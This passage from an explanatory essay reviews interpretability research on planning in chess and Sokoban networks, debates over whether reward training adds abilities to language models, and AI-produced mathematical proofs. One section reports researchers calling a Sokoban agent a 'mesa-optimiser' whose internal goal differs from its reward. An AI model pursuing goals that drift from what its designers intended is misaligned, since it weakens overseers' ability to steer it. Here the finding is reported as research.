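Schut and colleagues then discarded most of the concepts they had found. They kept a concept only if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games, and only if a second program that lacked the concept could learn to use it. In one example position, most players would use a rook to capture a pawn or piece on the side of the board where play is concentrated. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to the back rank so that it can regroup its pieces on the other side, which is the only plan that keeps its advantage.

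Four top grandmasters tried positions like this, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then found its choices more often. The sample is small, and comparing each player before and after leaves room for other explanations. The players may have learned AlphaZero's general habits rather than the particular concepts. Still, the result counts against the idea that AlphaZero's play surprises people only because complicated programs are unpredictable. If that were the only reason, studying a few examples should not have helped.

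These concepts have a stronger claim to be new and valuable than a single famous move does, because Schut and colleagues checked them against human games and found that experts could use them. The method's success is not independent evidence that AlphaZero had reasons for its plans, because the method assumes that one or more concepts motivate each plan. Schut and colleagues also conjecture that AlphaZero is more flexible because it lacks human habits about which concepts matter in which positions. That is plausible, but lacking those habits did not help KataGo with rings.

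### Looking ahead in a single pass

A concept such as the bishop pair describes the present position. To say that a network plans, researchers need evidence that it represents future moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for this in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. They studied its policy network alone, without the usual tree search. From 900,000 chess puzzles, they selected about 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version of it could not.

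In one puzzle, White moves a knight to the square g6, a pawn has to take it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice before the knight moves. Leela is convenient for testing this because its network keeps a separate set of activations for each square. Jenner and colleagues made a slightly altered copy of each position, for example by adding or removing a piece, and chose alterations that changed Leela's output a lot but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then reran Leela on the original position, replacing the activations for one square with those from the altered copy.

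In the tenth layer, replacing the activations for the square where the third move would land (h4 in the example) reduced the odds of the right first move by an amount equivalent to a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the first move's landing square, the most influential other square had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

One component often carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, blocking this connection had an effect at least as large as a drop from 50% to 18%. A probe predicted the third move's landing square correctly 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe fitted to an untrained network.

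Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that seemed to require looking ahead, so the positions are not typical of chess. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other 17%. The researchers also followed only one line of play, so they did not test whether the network compares several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work to positions up to seven moves ahead and found evidence that the network considers alternative lines, though how far it looks depends strongly on the position. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) broke the network's calculation into simpler parts and also reported signs of parallel reasoning.

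The network sometimes finds the winning line but plays something else. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the same network would choose if its calculation stopped at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which stopping at an earlier layer would have produced the correct move, but the final output was a different one. Nearly half of these puzzles end in checkmate. When they repeated the earlier tests on these puzzles, the future moves still affected the network's calculation much as they did in the puzzles it solved.

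In 87% of these puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that its last layers had learned a general preference for safety. They tested this by changing the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, and the network then solved 71.7% of the puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129, so the preference for safety is sometimes useful. In the failed puzzles, the training method would not have encouraged this preference, since the search that supplies Leela's training targets put 93% of its weight on the right move.

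This network therefore calculates future moves but also has memorised reactions that can override the calculation, so sceptics who expect memorised reactions are partly right. A network may not follow a plan found inside it.

Leela is also a real case much like the copy of a reward-trained agent that Butlin imagined and did not count as an agent. The version that Jenner and colleagues studied learned by imitating the results of an earlier model's search. By Butlin's standard, it seems not to act for a goal, even though it represents future moves and uses them. Anyone who finds that hard to accept has a reason to give more weight to what a network does inside and less to how it learned. Because this version learned by imitation, it is also only indirect evidence about what reward can teach.

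### Routes that a Sokoban agent makes and revises

More direct evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse until each one stands on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a single push into a corner can make the level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that had learned the game from reward, without being given a model of how the boxes move. One might expect such training to produce only habits.

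The agent's network has three layers, each with 32 activations for every square of the board, and the agent runs through them three times before each step. Bush and colleagues fitted probes to predict two things about each square: whether the agent would later step onto it, and from which direction, and whether the agent would push a box off it, and in which direction. When these predictions are drawn as arrows on the board, they usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Sometimes a longer route replaces one that runs into an obstacle, or the agent switches a box to a different target. When the researchers made the agent wait before its first move, the probes predicted its later actions more accurately.

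To test whether the agent follows these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels where it could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one. Without intervention, the agent takes the short path. They wanted to make it take the long path without changing the board.

For each possible reading, a probe has a list of weights, one for every activation at the square. It multiplies the activations by the weights, adds up the results, and gives the reading with the highest total. An invented example with two activations instead of 32 shows how to change a reading. Suppose a square on the short path has activations (3, 1), and the weights are (1, 0) for "the agent will arrive from the left" and (0, 2) for "the agent will never come here". The totals are

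left: 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3

never: 3 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2

so the probe predicts that the agent will arrive from the left. Adding the weights for "never" to the activations gives (3, 3), and the totals become

left: 3 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 3

never: 3 × 0 + 3 × 2 = 6

The probe now predicts that the agent will never step onto this square. Bush and colleagues made this kind of change to squares along the short path at every step. They also added the weights for the correct direction of travel to the first square of the long path, until the agent stepped onto that square.

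The new readings prove nothing, because they follow from arithmetic, but the agent then took the long path, reached the boxes and solved the level. In the illustrated example, the researchers had marked only the first square of the long path, so the agent had to supply the rest of the route. After four steps, the probe showed a different plan.

The team tried this on 200 levels, made from 25 designs in eight orientations each. Changing the last layer worked 98.8% of the time, while random weights worked 27.8% of the time on average, varying very widely between attempts. A similar change made the agent push a box along a longer route in 80.6% of cases, compared with 4.1% for random weights.

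These levels were simple, but Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used about 24,000 cases from hard levels in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. Changing a probe's reading of a box's direction had the intended effect 49% of the time, or 82.5% if any of the three other directions counted as a success. Another probe predicted which box the agent would push next, and scored 74 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy. But changing its reading worked only 5.5% of the time, so the agent seems to make little use of what that probe reads.

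Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues later traced much of the same network's calculation in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). They found sets of activations, called path channels, each representing movement in one direction. A high number at a square in a "right" channel means a box there will go right. Connections between the channels extend a route a few squares at a time. Obstacles add negative numbers, which spread back along the route and erase it. Where two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

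Erasing the information that the 59 path channels carried from one step to the next reduced the agent's success rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%. The larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain this difference, because erasing 37 of them picked at random still reduced the success rate by 41.3%. The researchers also made the connections that extend routes 1.4 times as strong, and the agent then solved a 40 by 40 board. It had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, so memorising them would have helped little.

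The 2024 study also examines a habit that looks pointless. Early in a level, the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward by 0.1. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the agent wait for six steps at the start, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. When they trained new agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty, the agents often stood still instead of circling. The agent's routes were also worse than usual when a circle began and improved faster than usual during it. So the circling seems to give the network more time to calculate, much as Teschner's wasps used their seemingly pointless trips into the burrow to turn round.

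This agent's design made planning easier to learn, because its memory has the same layout as the board and it runs several rounds of computation before each step. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a network of a different design and in an agent playing a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan. The three Sokoban papers are not entirely independent, because Adrià Garriga-Alonso worked on all of them, although the two teams trained their own networks.

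### Having a plan and having a purpose

Later parts of the Sokoban agent's network use its routes to choose moves, and changing the routes changes where the agent goes, so the routes, unlike a street map, don't depend on a human reader. This is a good reason to say that they are about the agent's future, whether or not anyone fits a probe to detect them. It also makes the agent more than a set of fixed responses that happen to suit the intentional stance.

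The agent's plans do not closely follow its reward, though. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign of the penalty per step in the path channels. The agent usually prefers the shorter of two routes because it connects a box to a target sooner, and the researchers exploited this to make the agent take the longer one. They describe the agent as a "mesa-optimiser", a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning, and argue that its goal differs slightly from the reward. If they are right, the claim that a trained agent can aim only at its reward is false even for an agent that plans well. A weaker version of the claim still holds, since the agent tries to put boxes on targets, which the reward was meant to encourage.

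Philosophers who define intention by what would have made the agent act differently could count this planning as a simple form of intention. But people who act on purpose can usually also say what they are trying to do and ask whether it is worth doing. The researchers found representations of boxes, targets and routes, but none that represented the agent's own goal as a goal. A target automatically causes the network to start forming a route, so the agent can plan to reach the target without representing that it is trying to.

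The agent can revise its plans, but it has not been seen to change its goal. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped forcing a bad plan on it, it usually formed a better one and followed it. When a misplaced box makes a level impossible to finish, the agent walks in circles until time runs out. A person might lose interest in the targets and start arranging the boxes in a pattern. None of the parts that researchers have identified in the network would produce such a change of goal, although they could not interpret 21 of its 96 channels.

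## Language models trained with reward: new abilities or better selection

The Sokoban agent started training with no information about boxes or targets, so its abilities in the game came from that training and the design of its network. A language model has already learned from text, including mathematics and computer code, before anyone rewards it for solving problems. If it then solves a hard problem, the reward may have given it a new ability, or may only have made it more likely to produce an answer it could have produced before.

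### Training with checkable rewards

The usual method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, suits problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes out its reasoning and a final answer, and the checker gives a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. For code, the checker runs the code on a set of tests. The reward doesn't depend on the reasoning, so a bad argument that happens to reach the right answer gets the same reward as a sound one.

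In one common version, the model answers each problem eight times, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. Suppose the model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts. The chance that all eight attempts fail is 0.98⁸, or about 85%. When they all fail, the model learns nothing, because no answer scored better than the others. If one attempt succeeds, the model becomes a little more likely to reason that way again, and the next success tends to come sooner. If the model never solves a problem, it learns nothing from the reward, however many times it tries.

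This seems to support Roitblat's complaint that reward cannot create alternatives, since the first candidates come from the base model, the model before reward training. As with the newcomer's routes, each success changes the later candidates, but how far these can move from the first ones is an open question.

### What many attempts can reveal

To find out whether the base model could already solve a problem, researchers let it try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

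pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Take an invented test with two problems. The base model solves each of them in 2% of its attempts. After reward training, the model solves one of them 90% of the time and never solves the other. The average scores are:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 45% |
| 35 | 50.7% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.4% | 50% |

With one attempt per problem, the trained model looks more than twenty times as good as the base model. From 35 attempts onwards, the base model is ahead. This pattern suggests better selection rather than new abilities, because the trained model solves nothing that the base model could not solve given enough attempts, and it can no longer solve one of the two problems.

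Lucky guesses can also produce a crossing. If every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a program that guesses at random has a 23% chance of being right at least once in 256 attempts. A base model that writes varied nonsense could therefore overtake a trained model that keeps giving the same wrong answer. Researchers can guard against this by reading the reasoning, or by using programming problems, where a guess is very unlikely to pass a whole set of tests.

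A model that fails every attempt at a problem may still be able to solve it. If it succeeds on average once in 10,000 attempts, it has only a 2.5% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts.

### Evidence that reward mostly selects

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for such crossings in publicly available models. For mathematics, they tested three sizes of Qwen2.5, from 7 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on six sets of problems, from school exercises to competition questions. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On a set called Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.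 Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and in mathematical problems with pictures.

They also checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models could solve. On a set of school problems, each model answered 25 such questions. The base model gave at least one sound argument for 24 of its answers, and the trained model for 23. In a harder competition, the base model did so for five of six, leaving aside one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. The samples are small, but they make it unlikely that luck explains the crossings.

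Another test measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a high probability to a text. The trained model's answers had low perplexity under the base model, so they were answers the base model already tended to give. This test covered only two competition problems, with 16 answers to each from each model, so it is much weaker evidence than the crossings.

The result held for all six training methods that Yue and colleagues compared. In each case, the trained model's score with one attempt stayed more than 40 points below the base model's score with 256 attempts, so the trained models had not learned to find reliably what the base model could find occasionally. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's worked solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts, which suggests that it had learned ways of reasoning that the base model lacked.

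In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) checked whether a model produced at least one verified solution to each question within a fixed number of attempts, before and after reward training. After training, the model solved some questions that the base model had not solved in its attempts, but it failed on a larger number that the base model had solved.

*OMEGA* (2025) tested three kinds of generalisation, "exploratory, compositional, and transformative", which are close to Boden's three kinds of creativity. Reward training greatly improved accuracy on isolated skills, often to above 69%. The gains did not reliably carry over to problems that combined two skills, and accuracy did not improve on problems that combined greatest common divisors with the roots of polynomials. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings on problems that required a new strategy.

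### Evidence that reward can add abilities

Mingjie Liu and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it was given. The starting model had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning, so it was not strictly a base model. Liu also worked on the study by Wu and colleagues, so the disagreement is hard to attribute to rival camps.

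In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) used invented skills to test whether reward training gives a model new abilities. They taught a model a set of rules for changing strings of letters. One rule might reverse a string and another might double its last letter, so applying both would turn "cat" into "tac" and then "tacc". After reward training on pairs of rules, the model could apply pairs it had not practised and also longer chains. Training it to imitate correct answers on the same data did not have this effect. Because the researchers had made up the rules, the model is unlikely to have learned how to combine them from the text it was first trained on.

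Later work found something similar in less artificial tasks. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined ordinary mathematical problems together, so that the model needed the answer to one before it could solve the next. Training on chains of two problems, rather than only on single problems, raised average accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion. These figures are averages over eight attempts, so we cannot tell from them whether the base model could have solved the chains with several hundred.

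Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, examined the form of the solutions. In their task, Countdown, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3, 4 and 5, it could make 49 as (2 + 5) × (3 + 4), which splits the work into two equal parts, or 46 as 2 × (3 + 4 × 5), where each operation depends on the result of the one nested inside it. After reward training, models solved problems with more numbers than they had practised on and used structures that had not appeared in training. They mastered the balanced structures first and remained poor at ones with deep nesting on the right. Park and colleagues argue that pass@k misses this kind of progress because it records only whether an answer was correct.

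*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts the limit that Yue's group found and tests a way past it. The researchers used repeated attempts to find problems at the edge of a model's ability. They then gave the model guidance from a teacher on those problems and used reward to consolidate what it had learned. Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models scored higher both with one attempt and with 256. But the new ways of reasoning came from the teacher, so this is not evidence that reward alone would have produced them.

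### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers trained their models on and for how long. Most of the models that Yue's group tested were trained on standard mathematical problems, which resemble much of the text that base models learn from. Liu's group trained for longer and on more varied tasks, including puzzles that their starting model handled badly, and Yuan's group used rules that no model could have seen before. Training with reward can add more when the base model knows the parts of a task but has rarely seen them combined.

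Whether training adds a new ability also depends on whether "ability" refers to a single step or to a whole solution. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, and the base model gets each step right half the time. It then solves the problem about once in a million attempts, and its pass@256 is about 0.02%. If reward on shorter problems raises the accuracy of each step to 95%, the model solves the 20-step problem 36% of the time. Training has only made the model favour steps it could already take, but it can now often solve a problem that the base model would almost never solve. This is selection, but on Dennett's view that doesn't rule out creativity, since he thought that *Hamlet* came from selection too.

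Pass@k is also a strange test of originality. DeepMind's engineers estimated that a human would play move 37 about once in 10,000 times. A program that drew its moves at random with human probabilities would then have a 63% chance of playing it at least once in 10,000 attempts at that position. By this standard, a program that only imitated people could already find the move, and AlphaGo contributed only the decision to play it, which is what most people who admire the move admire. Yue and colleagues recognise the general problem, since even random text would contain the right argument given an astronomical number of attempts. They answer that their base models succeed within 128 to 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number. This is a good defence of their claim about where the trained models' abilities came from, but it is less relevant to whether choosing the right idea can be creative.

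### Loss of variety

The reward does not favor keeping more than one way of solving a problem. Suppose a model uses each of two correct methods in 10% of its attempts. If one happens to come up more often in the first few rounds, training reinforces it more, so it comes up even more often. The other method can gradually disappear even though it never failed. Silver's group suspected a similar narrowing in AlphaGo's reward-trained policy network.

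Yue and colleagues tracked this narrowing during training. The model's success with a single attempt at its training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while its success with 256 attempts steadily fell. They tried several remedies. Having the model write 32 answers per problem during training instead of eight helped slightly. Making the trained model choose its words more randomly, until its output was as varied as the base model's, also helped slightly, but the base model still did better, so extra randomness could not restore everything the model had lost. Adding a penalty for moving too far from the base model left single-attempt accuracy about the same and made success with 128 attempts much worse, although such a penalty might be expected to preserve variety.

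Variety in wording can hide a lack of variety in results. Entropy measures how spread out a set of choices is. If a model gives four answers equally often, the entropy of its answers is 2 bits. If it gives one of them 97% of the time and each of the others 1%, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. Wu and colleagues found that some trained models became less certain, on average, about which word to write next, while their final answers became more concentrated. Someone reading a few of the solutions might think the model was exploring widely, when it was reaching the same answer in different ways.

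When only one answer is correct, training is meant to concentrate the model's answers on it. Losing variety matters when the favoured answer is wrong, or when an unusual method would help solve other problems. These experiments tested problems with known solutions, so they provide little evidence about stories or pictures. Researchers can also reward variety directly, as Zahavy's group did in chess.

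### Open problems in mathematics

Unsolved problems are a better test of novelty, because the model cannot have read the solution. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test of 68 such problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose the ones he considered most significant and difficult. Models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step.

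Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that was not yet public, proved one conjecture and found a counterexample to another. The other four models solved nothing. Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets. Astra solved the first two problems again every time. It also solved three more, one in two of four attempts and the other two in one of three attempts each. Every solution to these three problems cost more than the original $300 limit, so Astra may have needed the extra money as much as the extra attempts. Another 172 attempts on the remaining problems failed.

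On 6 October 2026 OpenAI announced a much larger set of results in "Sharing AI progress in mathematics". It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems, and it released the model's 722 manuscripts on 372 of them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%. By 29 October, the results page for Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of its 68 problems as solved, many of them by manuscripts in this release.

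Some of the manuscripts have been checked more thoroughly than others. Leech and colleagues count complete Lean proofs for 42% of the problems, while Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) puts the number at 127, or about a third. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them because of a sign error. OpenAI also revised 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

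A Lean proof guarantees that the conclusion follows, but people still have to check that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians care about and that the proof matches the written paper. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

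Five physicists examined a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically consistent, and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they checked that the Lean version stated the right problem but did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. The same month, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. In late November, Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), relaying a Financial Times report, described that proof as still under assessment, although some members of the Lean community were fully confident in it.

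### How original the proofs are

Correctness is easier to establish than originality, and specialists have given quite different verdicts on originality. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes a mathematician who credited the model with original and ingenious ideas. OpenAI published ten more results in August, and experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

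Other proofs extend existing work. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the computer scientist Yuen discusses a proof of a theorem that he had proved in a weaker form in 2016. The new proof starts where his paper stopped and gets past the limits of his method with techniques that he thinks specialists in other fields probably know. The Yang–Mills proof builds on Tadeusz Balaban's work from the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of that problem, told Mint that ten people like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s.

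One of the October results concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros have real parts between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that every one of them has real part ½. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above ⅞. Nobody had previously ruled out zeros in a strip of any fixed width, and the statement proved in Lean is short, which leaves little room for error. Leech and colleagues suggest that the proof may still contain little original work, because the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. In Boden's terms that would be combinational creativity, which can still be surprising. The number theorist Frank Calegari called it a strong result that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the full Riemann hypothesis.

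The best candidates for transformational creativity are the proofs of a 1979 conjecture that OpenAI and Anthropic published separately in late November. The conjecture concerns which formulas a computer can evaluate efficiently. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that several recent results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, and infers that AI is now making general tools as well as solving separate problems. If mathematicians adopt that framework and it leads them to ask different questions, the case for transformational creativity will be much stronger than it is for any single proof. It is too early to know whether this will happen, since nobody has yet documented a full human review of the proofs of the 1979 conjecture.

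Many mathematicians doubt the value of a proof that nobody understands. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London, found that one of OpenAI's October proofs settled a question his research depended on. He told the Financial Times that he did not know whether anyone understood the proof. Terence Tao argued in a lecture that solving problems is only a means to the broader ends of mathematics, according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*. In September, 28 winners of the Fields Medal warned that companies might close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or understanding. Marcus du Sautoy was happier, because AI had helped him settle a conjecture he had worked on for 40 years.

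These criticisms recall the charge that a trained agent cannot revise its measure of success. A checker can reward a valid proof but cannot measure whether the proof explains anything, and in October OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems. Some qualities mathematicians want in a proof, such as brevity, are measurable. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic used Claude to shorten the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A designer could reward brevity too, but a short proof can still be obscure.

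### How much of this came from reward

The mathematical results show what finished systems can do, but these systems have several sources of ability besides reward. Astra had learned a wide range of existing mathematics from text. In Epoch AI's test, it could also run calculations, delegate parts of the work to subagents, and search an offline library of 476,000 papers. It could check a draft proof in Lean and try again if the check failed, so it did a good deal of generating and testing during the attempt, after training had ended.

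Indirect evidence suggests that the training that follows training on text matters a lot. OpenAI has published a graph of how well its base models predict text they have not seen. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Zvi notes that the results changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although the finished models improved greatly. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. Those stages include reward but also other methods, such as imitating worked examples. At least one critic also suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement. Base models have begun to improve again since GPT-5.3, so they may have contributed more to the newest mathematical results.

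A direct test would give a base model the same tools, library and budget as the trained model and count how often each one finds a proof. Checking the proofs in Lean would rule out lucky guesses. If the base model found one of Astra's five solutions within a few hundred attempts, that would be strong evidence of selection. If it failed, we wouldn't know whether it lacked the idea, couldn't carry a long argument through, or had never learned to use the tools properly. At Epoch AI's limit of $300 per attempt, 256 attempts at a single problem could cost almost $77,000, and only OpenAI has access to the base model.
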